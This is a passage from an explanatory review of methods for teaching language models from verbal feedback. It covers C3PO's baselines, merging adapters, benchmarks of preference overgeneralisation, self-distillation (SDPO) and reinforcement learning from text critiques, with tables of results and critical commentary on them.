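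C3PO was compared with five other methods. Two put the feedback in the prompt, with an instruction to apply it only where it is relevant. The other three fine-tune the model on parts of C3PO's data.

| Method | How it uses the feedback | In-scope adherence | Out-of-scope change | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Prompting with reasoning | The same, but the model first explains whether the feedback applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
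| Context distillation | Supervised fine-tuning on the revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.6005 |
| Context distillation with preservation | The same, plus the original answers to other prompts | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO alone | DPO on the revision pairs | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.4045 |
| C3PO | DPO on the revision pairs, plus the original answers to other prompts | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.7065 |

C3PO had the highest combined score. Prompting followed the feedback more closely, but it changed answers outside the feedback's scope more than three times as much as C3PO did. Asking the prompted model to reason about whether the feedback was relevant halved this unwanted change, but it also removed much of the wanted change, so the combined score barely changed.

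The comparison with context distillation plus preservation is the most informative about C3PO's design. Both methods train on the same revised answers and on the original model's answers to near-scope and out-of-scope prompts. They differ mainly in that context distillation trains the model to imitate the revised answer, while C3PO uses it as the preferred answer in a pair. The two methods caused about the same change outside the scope, but C3PO's adherence score was 0.20 higher. That supports the use of preference pairs, although Stephan and colleagues describe tuning the loss weights only for C3PO.

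On in-scope prompts, DPO alone scored 24 points lower on adherence than C3PO. This is surprising, because C3PO only adds supervised terms that limit how much the model changes. One possible explanation is likelihood displacement, which the supervised terms would counteract by training the model to predict its own ordinary answers. Stephan and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

Results also varied a lot between pieces of feedback. The paper gives C3PO's adherence as 0.563 ± 0.031. If 0.031 is the standard error over 100 pieces of feedback, as seems likely, the standard deviation between pieces is about 0.31. Some users would have got much lower adherence than the average.

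### What the numbers mean

In the table, C3PO's adherence to feedback is 11 points lower than prompting's, and out-of-scope change falls from 0.503 to 0.150, a drop of 35 points, or 70% in relative terms. In the abstract of the published version, however, Stephan and colleagues write that C3PO follows feedback about as well as prompting does and reduces overgeneralisation by 30%. The 30% may be the share that remains, since 0.150 is 30% of 0.503.

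The combined scores are less impressive when compared with that of a model that ignores the feedback, which scores 0.5 because its adherence and out-of-scope change are both 0. DPO alone scores below this baseline, and prompting scores only 9 points above it.

The ranking also depends on giving equal weight to adherence and preservation. C3PO beats prompting unless adherence makes up more than about 76% of the combined score. If adherence makes up less than about 21%, the model that ignores all feedback beats C3PO. No weight is obviously correct. For example, someone who emails their boss once a week will send far more out-of-scope prompts than in-scope ones, but may care much more about that one email.

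Some of the out-of-scope change is probably noise. Sampling is random, so the original model could answer the same prompt differently a second time, and GPT-4 might arbitrarily prefer one of the two answers. Because $S_{\text{out}}$ uses absolute values, these errors don't cancel out. If GPT-4 favoured one of two equivalent answers by a single step in a fifth of cases, an unchanged model would have an $S_{\text{out}}$ of 0.1, which would account for most of C3PO's 0.150. Comparing the original model's answers with a second sample of its own would have shown how much of the change is noise, but the paper doesn't report this.

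The scoring template could also hide real overgeneralisation, because GPT-4 has to judge which answer implements the feedback better "given the prompt". When the prompt is an email to a friend, GPT-4 could reasonably decide that the feedback about the boss is irrelevant and rate the answers as equal, even if one has lost its emojis. The 14 rule-based pieces avoid this problem, but the paper does not report their results separately.

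### What the test leaves out

The scores are weak evidence about messages from real users because the test prompts closely resemble the training prompts. GPT-4 wrote the in-scope and near-scope prompts, half of the feedback and most of the grades. If it misinterpreted a user's phrase, such as "work emails", a model that learnt the same error would still score well. Stephan and colleagues do not report checking GPT-4's labels or grades against human judgement. They also tuned the training settings on ten of the human-written pieces of feedback, which may have raised the scores slightly.

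The scores also don't measure side effects unrelated to the feedback, such as less accurate or more repetitive answers. Stephan and colleagues reason that behaviour is most likely to change in the respect that the feedback addresses. The appendix has a template for having GPT-4 compare the helpfulness of two answers, but the paper reports no helpfulness scores.

One sample answer suggests that such scores would have been useful. The feedback asks for a question-and-answer format in brochures for a healthcare clinic, and the prompt is about the clinic's partnership with local schools. The model trained with C3PO uses the right format, but its first answer ends with "These programs include:" and no list follows, and two later answers contain the same sentence about reaching a larger audience. The answer from ordinary prompting has neither fault. A single example cannot show how common such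 faults are, but Stephan and colleagues noticed that all the fine-tuning methods produced worse text when the adapters had a rank (the inner dimension of their small matrices) above 64, the value they used.

All of this evidence comes from one model with 7 billion parameters. No independent group appears to have published a replication, or a test of C3PO on a larger or more recent model.

### Adding adapters together

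People give more than one piece of feedback, and retraining from scratch for every combination would be expensive. C3PO's use of low-rank adapters offers a shortcut. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices and two pieces of feedback have produced the changes $\Delta W_1$ and $\Delta W_2$, a model with both adapters computes

$$(W + \Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2)\,h = Wh + \Delta W_1 h + \Delta W_2 h$$

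for an internal vector $h$. Suppose the first adapter is about emails to the boss and the second about Python questions. They will not interfere if $\Delta W_2 h$ has little effect when the prompt is an email and $\Delta W_1 h$ has little effect when it is a Python question. C3PO's supervised terms push in this direction, because they discourage each adapter from changing answers outside its own scope.

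Stephan and colleagues tested this with 20 pieces of feedback in ten pairs. When they added the two adapters in each pair, they found almost no loss of adherence and no increase in out-of-scope change. They present this as an initial investigation, and do not describe a test with three or more adapters or with conflicting feedback, such as a request for brief emails to the boss and another for detailed work emails.

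Small side effects could also accumulate. If each adapter independently had a 5% chance of spoiling an answer to an unrelated prompt, two adapters would spoil about 10% of such answers, and ten would spoil about 40%.

Other studies have found that merging adapters can reduce accuracy. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) tested four adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Merging them in the simplest way reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems from 70.7% to 60.3% and on programming problems from 62.8% to 44.5%, while results on harder mathematics hardly changed. Scaling the adapters down by half before adding them kept the school mathematics score close to the original. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), where each adapter stored the contents of a document, answers got steadily worse as the number of merged adapters rose from one to five, even though every adapter was relevant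 to the question. *HiP-LoRA* (2026) found that merging ordinary adapters harmed some subjects more than others, with near-total failure in some. Its own method, which restricts the directions in which each adapter can change the model, reduced the average loss from 13.8 to 4.7 points when combined with a more careful merging rule.

The adapters in these experiments taught skills or facts, and their training had no equivalent of C3PO's near-scope data. An adapter that only removes emojis from certain emails may be easier to combine with others. Given these results, though, it is still risky to assume that C3PO's success with two adapters would carry over to twenty.

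*LoRA on the Go* (2025) weights each adapter according to the input instead of using a fixed sum, so that unrelated adapters have almost no influence on the answer. It argues that this limits interference. Applied to C3PO, this method would switch on the emoji adapter only for prompts that looked like emails to the boss. It would depend on recognising those prompts correctly, which is also the main difficulty with prompting.

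### Whether newer models still overgeneralise from a prompt

Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 is weak by current standards, so better models might follow a sentence in the prompt without applying it everywhere. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on a related problem. Many chatbots now store their users' preferences and add them to the prompt of every conversation. A user who likes jokes and emojis in everyday chat would not want them in a letter asking a court for more time.

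The paper's benchmark has ten invented users, each with about 152 stored facts and preferences. Five of these are preferences about how the model should write, covering its role, style, tone, use of markers such as emojis, and the user's nickname. The model writes on each user's behalf in 39 formal situations, such as resolving a discrepancy with a tax agent or applying for a loan. This gives 1,950 pairs of a user's preference and a situation, and in each pair the preference is either appropriate or not. Three of the paper's authors labelled the pairs independently, and the benchmark includes only those on which they agreed.

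Yoon and colleagues measured how often a model applied preferences it should have left out (the misapplication rate) and how often it applied appropriate ones. They used DeepSeek-R1 to classify whether each answer reflected each preference, and its classifications agreed with those of human annotators on 88.67% of a sample of 300. They also tried adding an instruction to include suitable preferences and suppress unsuitable ones. The table shows the four models for which they report full results both with and without this instruction.

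| Model | Misapplied, default prompt | Misapplied, with the instruction | Appropriately applied, default prompt | Appropriately applied, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.48% | 12.80% | 88.69% | 84.87% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.15% | 40.68% | 87.63% | 84.84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.99% | 14.04% | 87.93% | 84.75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.95% | 21.52% | 87.33% | 86.55% |

With the default prompt, Gemini 3 Pro was about as likely to apply a preference when it was inappropriate as when it was appropriate. In the paper's examples, models describe a rental history from a comedian's perspective and document a legal dispute as a school newsletter. All ten models could list the stored preferences perfectly when asked, so forgetting was not the problem. Emojis and nicknames were harder to suppress than roles and styles.

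The unwanted preferences could also make the letters less effective. When the memory contained preferences, Gemini 3 Pro's task-completion score fell from 4.86 to 3.75 on a five-point scale, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 4.64 to 4.18. The scores of DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 did not fall.

A one-off instruction in the prompt removed 85% of Gemini 3 Pro's misapplications and 74% of Claude's, and lowered appropriate use by less than four points. C3PO removed 70% of the out-of-scope change that prompting caused in Mistral, but lowered adherence by 11 points. These results measure different things, but they show that the case for training is weaker with a model that responds well to such an instruction. Stephan and colleagues' prompting baseline already included one, and Mistral's out-of-scope change was still 0.503.

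In the two model families that Yoon and colleagues compared, turning on reasoning increased both appropriate and inappropriate use of preferences. With the added instruction, though, Qwen3 did better on both measures with reasoning than without it.

The stored preferences in BenchPreS, such as a liking for a humorous tone, do not specify where they apply, so the model has to infer from social norms that a tax agent is the wrong audience. The feedback in C3PO's experiments includes its scope, as in "when drafting emails to my boss", so the model has much less to infer. Even a fairly small model can follow simple, explicit conditions. In *Test, then Route* (2026), Gemma-3-4B was right 96.4% of the time on rules of the form "if this holds, answer A, otherwise B". Those rules call for a short fixed answer, which is easier than writing an email, but the result suggests that the rates in BenchPreS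 overstate how often current models would misapply the emoji sentence. There appears to be no direct test of this, which would involve putting Stephan and colleagues' 100 pieces of feedback into the prompts of recent models.

### Choosing a reply and writing one

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested more recent models on preferences about an answer's content instead of its tone. Each of its 1,227 test items has one preference, one request and two situations. In one example, a user who likes very spicy food asks "What should I order?" In the first situation, the user is choosing dinner for themselves, and in the second, they are sharing a bowl with somebody who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The preference should guide the answer only in the first situation.

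The models took the test in two forms, choosing from four ready-made replies in one and writing their own in the other. To succeed on an item, a model had to respond appropriately in both situations. The table shows five of the eight models.

| Model | Chose appropriate replies in both situations | Wrote appropriate answers in both situations | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
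| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

The models were much better at choosing replies than at writing them. Even on items where Claude Opus 5 picked the right reply both times, it used the preference in both of its written answers 89% of the time. The two forms are scored differently, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the pattern holds for every model.

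Lu and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, which pointed out that a preference can be true of the user without applying to the current situation. When choosing replies with this prompt, Claude Opus 5 picked the preference-based reply in the wrong situation 3.6% of the time, down from 11.5%, but it also picked that reply less often in the right situation (67.6%, down from 76.4%). The prompt had less effect on written answers. GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 17.9% to 26.8%, while Kimi K3's fell slightly, from 10.6% to 9.5%. Adding an instruction therefore worked less reliably here than it did for Gemini 3 Pro in BenchPreS.

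Some of the failures are debatable. In one item, the user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn, spending the credit on food and getting coffee elsewhere later. The benchmark counts this as a failure because the answer follows the preference instead of working within the budget. A user with such firm tastes might well agree with the advice. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that gave an option for each possibility without committing to either, though a user might find those helpful.

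The human checks give the situation labels reasonable support. Two annotators reviewed 200 items after 107 of them had been revised, and both confirmed the original labels in 180, including all 93 unrevised items. They did not review any written answers, which only another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored, so the low success rates for writing are less certain than the rates for choosing. As in BenchPreS, the user in this benchmark never says when the preference applies.

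### A bias towards applying preferences

Models that can pick the right reply but not write it may identify a preference as out of place and still use it. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) tried to find where this goes wrong. They tested four open models on the cases from BenchPreS in four ways. The model either labelled each preference "Apply" or "Suppress" without answering, wrote only the answer, did both in the same response, or wrote the answer from a prompt that included labels collected in a separate call.

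The table shows how many of the inappropriate preferences the models labelled correctly and how strongly those preferences came through in the answers. GPT-5.4 scored this leakage from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

| Model | Labelled correctly, labels only | Labelled correctly, with an answer to follow | Leakage when answering directly | Leakage with labels from a separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
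| Ministral-3-8B | 84% | 19% | 9.33 | 2.71 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 79% | 66% | 9.04 | 3.32 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91% | 77% | 9.51 | 1.84 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99% | 90% | 9.44 | 1.06 |

Gemma-4-31B correctly rejected 99% of the inappropriate preferences when it only had to judge them, but when it wrote answers directly, the answers reflected those preferences almost completely. The smallest model judged far less accurately when it also had to write an answer, even though it gave its labels first.

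Two explanations are possible. The task of answering might make the model worse at telling appropriate preferences from inappropriate ones. Or the model might still tell them apart but lean towards applying everything. To separate these, Jang and colleagues measured a decision score for each preference at the moment when the model was about to give its label:

$$s = \log p(\text{Apply}) - \log p(\text{Suppress}).$$

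Jang and colleagues found that when the prompt also asked for an answer, the scores of appropriate and inappropriate preferences rose for every model and dataset. The probability that a random appropriate preference scored higher than a random inappropriate one stayed almost the same. This pattern is consistent with the model acquiring a bias that raises both sets of scores together. If it had lost the ability to discriminate, the two sets would overlap more.

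The rise ranged from 0.3 to 5.2. For Ministral-3-8B on BenchPreS it was about 3, which multiplies the odds of "Apply" by roughly 20. A rise of that size would take the probability of applying a preference from 10%, when the model only judges, to about 70%. The length of the task did not cause the rise. When the prompt required the model to follow its labels with the fixed phrase "Task completed." instead of an answer, the score rose by only 0.1.

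Correcting the bias improved the labels. Jang and colleagues estimated the average rise on a fifth of the data and subtracted it from the score before the model chose each label. Ministral-3-8B's accuracy on inappropriate preferences in BenchPreS went from 15% to 71% in this test. Collecting the labels in a separate call removed most of the leakage (last column of the table). The answers still reflected the appropriate preferences at least as well as before for three of the models, and almost exactly as well for Gemma.

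The remedy worked less well on RPEval, a benchmark about whether a preference fits the purpose of a request. A separate call reduced leakage from between 6.2 and 8.9 to between 4.5 and 6.2. The models' judgements were less accurate on this benchmark to begin with, and a separate decision helps only if it is right. The study covers only open models with up to 31 billion parameters, although Lu and colleagues' results are consistent with larger models having a similar bias.

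In Stephan and colleagues' reasoning baseline, Mistral first explained whether the feedback applied and then wrote its answer. This resembles deciding and answering in one response. On BenchPreS, Jang and colleagues found that this approach leaks less than answering directly but more than deciding in a separate call. Mistral's out-of-scope change fits that pattern, as it fell from 0.503 to 0.246 but remained well above C3PO's. Its 27-point drop in adherence does not fit, because a bias towards applying feedback should have kept adherence high. A model of that size may have reasoned badly about relevance.

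C3PO sets the scope of the feedback before any model answers a prompt, by having GPT-4 write the in-scope and near-scope prompts in separate steps. It is reasonable to infer that C3PO draws on the more reliable of the two abilities, judging where feedback applies, and avoids the bias that comes with answering, but no experiment has tested this. GPT-4's task also differs somewhat from the one in Jang and colleagues' study. GPT-4 invents prompts to match a label and can choose easy ones, whereas their models had to label whatever situation they received. After training, the model must answer new prompts without a separate step for deciding whether the feedback applies, so its behaviour depends on how well the training examples have taught it the boundary.

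The same finding suggests an alternative that needs no training. A chatbot could store the sentence about emojis, check in a separate call whether it applies to the current request, and add it to the prompt only if it does. The check would take extra time and computation on every request, whereas C3PO adds none once training is over. Storing the feedback as text would also let the user edit or delete it at any time. Stephan and colleagues did not include this method in their baselines, and there appears to be no published comparison of it with C3PO.

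## Training on critiques without preference pairs

C3PO uses feedback only to build its training data. Its loss includes prompts and answers, but not the user's feedback or the model's notes on what needed to change. Several newer methods use the critique in the training step, and they don't need preference pairs or a model to invent prompts for each piece of feedback.

### What a score leaves out

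*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two critiques, one of a correct but redundant answer and one of a compact answer full of typos. Both critiques might become a reward of 0.8, though the first answer needs cutting and the second needs proofreading. A comment like "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" has no obvious score. A comparison between two answers also leaves out the reason for the preference. C3PO loses less information, since the better answer in a revision pair shows what the user wanted.

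A single score also does not show where an answer went wrong. In the simplest version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), every token in the $i$th answer to a prompt gets the same advantage,

$$A_i = r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G),$$

where $r_i$ is that answer's reward and $G$ is the number of answers. The advantage determines how far training pushes a token's probability up or down. If a solution to a mathematics problem fails only in its last line, the correct steps before it get the same penalty as the error. If all the answers fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, although a critique of any of them could have been useful.

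Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested how much the content of a critique matters by replacing each critique with a sentence that stated only whether the previous answer was correct. The model trained with their self-distillation method then did worse on logic puzzles and mathematics.

### Feedback-conditional policies

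Luo and colleagues train a model to write the kind of answer that would receive a given comment. A reference model answers each prompt $x$, a critic comments on the answer $y$, and the model learns to produce that answer when the comment $z$ comes before the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FCP}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x),\;z\sim p(\cdot\mid x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big].$$

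This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the comment added to the input. It uses bad answers as well as good ones, because a bad answer is a correct example of what earns a bad comment. By Bayes' rule, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x,z) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(z\mid x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,p(z\mid x,y')}.$$

Suppose a model gives code alone in 20% of its answers to Python questions and adds an explanation in the other 80%. A critic writes "Just the code, as I wanted" in response to 60% of the code-only answers and 5% of the others. Of the answers that earned this comment, 75% contain code alone, so the trained model would give code alone 75% of the time when the comment is in its prompt. Luo and colleagues show that this distribution of answers also maximises the KL-regularised objective used in RLHF when $\beta = 1$ and the reward is $\log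 p(z\mid x,y)$, the log-probability of comment $z$ given question $x$ and answer $y$.

After this first stage, the model receives a favourable comment in its prompt, writes an answer meant to match it, and gets a new critique of that answer. Training then pairs the answer with the new critique instead of the original praise. If the prompt said "clear and correct" and the critic found a mistake, the answer becomes an example of one that receives that criticism.

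Luo and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-5-nano as the critic. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and to 38.7% after the second. GRPO, using scores from the same critic, reached 38.4%. On three general reasoning benchmarks, the method scored 47.8% and the best score-based method scored 47.5%. These differences are too small to show that comments work better than scores, but the results show that a model can learn about as much without optimising a score.

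Luo and colleagues still used scores to prepare the data. They chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each prompt for the first stage, and used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as praise.

The trained model responded to the comments. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it got 68.5% right with a favourable comment in the prompt and 17.1% with a comment that called the answer incoherent. A comment that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 23% to 74%. An ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 76% to 78% regardless of the comment.

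In the second stage, short answers earned praise for being concise, and training on that praise made later answers shorter still. Luo and colleagues had to remove comments about length to keep training stable. A user who wants code without explanations is asking for a similar kind of brevity, so the method might overshoot, as preference training did with bold headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment.

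The method also still needs the feedback in the prompt. To get emails without emojis, somebody would have to decide which requests the feedback applies to and add a comment such as "No emojis, as I asked" to each one.

### Self-distillation policy optimisation

Self-distillation trains a model without feedback in its prompt to match the predictions it makes with feedback there. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced a version called self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO) in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. The model first answers without feedback. It then calculates how probable each token of that answer would have been with the feedback in its prompt. In this second role the model is called the teacher, though it has the same parameters.

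The comparison gives each token its own advantage:

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. The advantage is negative if the feedback makes the token less likely and positive if it makes the token more likely. Training on these advantages is equivalent, on average, to minimising

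$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,z,y_{<t})\big),$$

with the second distribution held fixed during each update. Context distillation uses the divergence in the opposite direction and averages over answers written with the context in view. SDPO uses answers that the model wrote without it, so the training data contain the model's own mistakes.

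Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, illustrate the advantage with a user who asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Token in the answer | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Advantage |
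|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 90% | 92% | 0.02 |
| , (comma) | 80% | 4% | −3.00 |
| water | 70% | 60% | −0.15 |

The first word, "YES", was fine, so its advantage is close to zero. The answer went wrong at the comma, where the model should have stopped. After the comma, "water" is a natural next word with or without the complaint, so its penalty is small. Training makes the comma much less likely after "YES" on this prompt, and most of the lost probability should go to ending the answer there. Neither a person nor the model has to write the correct answer. The only extra computation is one more pass over the existing text.

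Summing SDPO's advantages over a whole answer gives $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)$, which has the same form as the reward implied by C3PO's pairs, so the two methods learn from nearly the same comparison. C3PO estimates it from many sampled pairs of answers, while SDPO calculates it directly for each token. C3PO's revisions also depend on the original answer, and its low $\beta$ exaggerates the difference. SDPO's teacher changes as the model trains, which can make learning unstable, so Hübotter and colleagues slow these changes.

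A complaint has opposite effects in a feedback-conditional policy and in SDPO. Luo and colleagues' feedback-conditional policy treats "incoherent and incomplete" as a description of the answer to write, and its accuracy collapses. In SDPO, Kleine Buening and colleagues present the complaint as a future message from the user, with an instruction to use it as guidance, so the model tries to avoid what the user complained about. SDPO therefore depends on the model's ability to interpret a complaint and act on it.

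The first experiments with SDPO used tasks with checkable answers. On programming problems, where the feedback included error messages and failed tests, Hübotter and colleagues reported 48.8% accuracy for Qwen3-8B, against 41.2% with GRPO. But Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, point out that training and evaluation used the same problems, with only some of each problem's tests held back. They repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and evaluation. SDPO had mostly taught the models to solve the problems they trained on. On the unseen problems, GRPO improved three models by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 percentage points, while SDPO lowered their accuracy by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points.

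SDPO can also fail in mathematics. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that it reduced the score of a base model (one without instruction tuning) to zero within 20 training steps, and attributes SDPO's instability in mathematics to the suppression of words such as "wait" and "hmm", which models use when they reconsider their reasoning.

### SDPO on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues applied SDPO to WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, using the user's next message as feedback. They began with WildFeedback, a selection of about 3% of WildChat weighted towards conversations with complaints, corrections or requests for changes. After removing conversations without a second user message, they had 14,000, which yielded about 50,000 triples of the conversation so far, an answer and the user's follow-up.

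GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in these conversations, so the models being trained learnt from other models' mistakes, unlike in SDPO's usual design. The table shows the trained models' scores before and after training. AlpacaEval 2.0 and the two ArenaHard-v2 columns measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers, IFEval tests whether it follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

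| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard-v2, maths and coding | ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, selected conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
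| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |

Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark when it trained on the selected conversations. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost 1.2 points on mathematics and coding. When Qwen3-8B trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, its gains on the first two benchmarks were about half as large, and it lost slightly on mathematics and coding. Two versions of OLMo 3 improved slightly on most measures.

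When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the old chatbots' answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. The improvement must therefore have come from the users' replies, or from how the model reinterpreted the answers in light of them.

Users often change the subject, and a good method should not update the model when they do. Kleine Buening and colleagues examined the advantages in 24 example conversations. In one, the user asks for an email about a project and then asks what 27 times 4 is. The advantages for the email are close to zero, because the second question doesn't bear on how to write it. When a user instead asks for a more formal version of a draft, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get large negative advantages. The mechanism works as intended in these examples, but they don't show how often it fails. Some unrelated follow-ups also produced weakly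 positive advantages, as mild approval would.

A second set of experiments tested whether SDPO could adapt a model to one user. Qwen3-8B simulated a user who liked concise, casual summaries suitable for beginners, and replied to Qwen3-4B's summaries. After 50 exchanges, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200 in over 95%. This was at least as good as putting a full description of the user's tastes in the prompt. In another run, the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, and the model soon adapted. Since Qwen3-8B also judged the summaries, the trained model may partly have learnt Qwen3-8B's own biases.

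### Reinforcement learning from text feedback

Song and colleagues let the model try again after reading a critique, then train it to do as well on the first attempt. In their self-distillation method, the model writes an answer $y_0$, receives a critique from a judge and writes a revised answer $y_1$. Training adjusts the probability of the revised answer given the original prompt alone, with the gradient

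$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y_1)-b_0)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\big].$$

$R$ is a reward for answer quality, and $b_0$ is the average reward of the first attempts. Training makes a revision more likely if its reward is above this average and less likely if it is below.

Comparing revisions with first attempts means the model can learn even when every revision is correct. Suppose two of eight first attempts are correct, and critiques make all eight revisions correct. GRPO would usually compare each revision with the average revision, which gives every revision an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing. Compared with the average first attempt, each revision has an advantage of 0.75. The better the critiques are, the more often all the revisions will be correct. If each has a 95% chance of being correct, all eight will be correct about two-thirds of the time.

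Like C3PO, Song and colleagues' method uses the model's own revisions, but it checks each one with a reward, whereas C3PO assumes that every revision is an improvement. Earlier methods for imitation learning from language feedback fine-tuned models only on good revisions. In Song and colleagues' experiments, adding a similar loss worked less well than their method, which also learns from revisions that fail.

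Their other method trains the model to predict the critique. It adds the following loss to ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{predict}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z\mid x,y)\big].$$

In this task, the prompt gives the model a question and an answer and asks for a critique. Luo and colleagues' method does the reverse, predicting the answer from the comment. The benefit for first attempts is less obvious here than in their method, since predicting criticism is not the same as avoiding it. Song and colleagues argue that predicting critiques helps the model form useful internal representations. When correct answers are rare, rewards contain little information, but even a failed answer gets a detailed critique.

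The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on first attempts without feedback. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. "GRPO, two attempts" includes the critique and revision during training but uses neither of the new losses.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
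| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, trained on the DAPO dataset | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, scored 1 to 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

On two of the three puzzles, showing the model critiques during training made almost no difference to its first attempts until one of the new losses was added. The gains in mathematics were much smaller than those on the puzzles. Results on the puzzles may have improved so much because a model that starts with almost no correct answers has the most to learn from critiques.

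An independent comparison in *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is less favourable. *MulFeRL* trained two models on mathematics, with GPT-4o writing the critiques for the methods that use them, and averaged accuracy over eight benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO scored 39.6%, critique prediction 39.1% and SDPO 38.8%. For Qwen3-4B, GRPO scored 61.2%, critique prediction 62.8% and SDPO 61.5%. Li and colleagues were promoting their own method and may have tuned it more carefully than the others, but the results suggest that the advantage of critique prediction and SDPO over GRPO is small outside the original test conditions.

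Their own method scored 46.3% and 68.4%. It uses a critique only when all of the model's answers to a problem are wrong, and then lets the model try again. If only some of the new answers are right, GRPO can train the model on the difference. If all are right, training compares them with the earlier failures using a loss much like DPO's. Removing that loss lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 78.7% to 76.1%. Like C3PO, the best-performing method in this comparison uses critiques to create pairs of better and worse answers, but it pairs them only after a program has confirmed which is better.

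### Critiques that follow the model's own steps

SDPO can give its teacher many kinds of extra information, including a correct solution, an error message or a critique. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared two of these on difficult mathematics problems. The teacher received either a reference solution or a critique that copied the model's correct steps word for word, corrected the first wrong step and continued in the model's own notation. QwQ-32B wrote the critiques with access to the reference solution.

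Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 282 problems and tested on 30 others, with 12 attempts at each. GRPO, where the only feedback was whether each answer was right, reached an accuracy of 19.72%. Self-distillation reached 30.56% with reference solutions and 35.83% with critiques.

That lead is probably overstated. Kara and Ersoy picked each method's best checkpoint by its score on the same 30 problems. By the end of training, the gap to GRPO was about 8 points. The teacher also used Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, while the model being trained did not. Adhinarta and colleagues found that in a similar method with this arrangement, copying the thinking mode's habits mattered much more than the reference solution did. Part of the gain over GRPO could therefore have come from something other than critiques.

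Comparing critiques with reference solutions avoids this problem because both used the same teacher settings. The 5.27-point difference is about 19 of 360 attempts on a single test of 30 problems, so it is suggestive at best.

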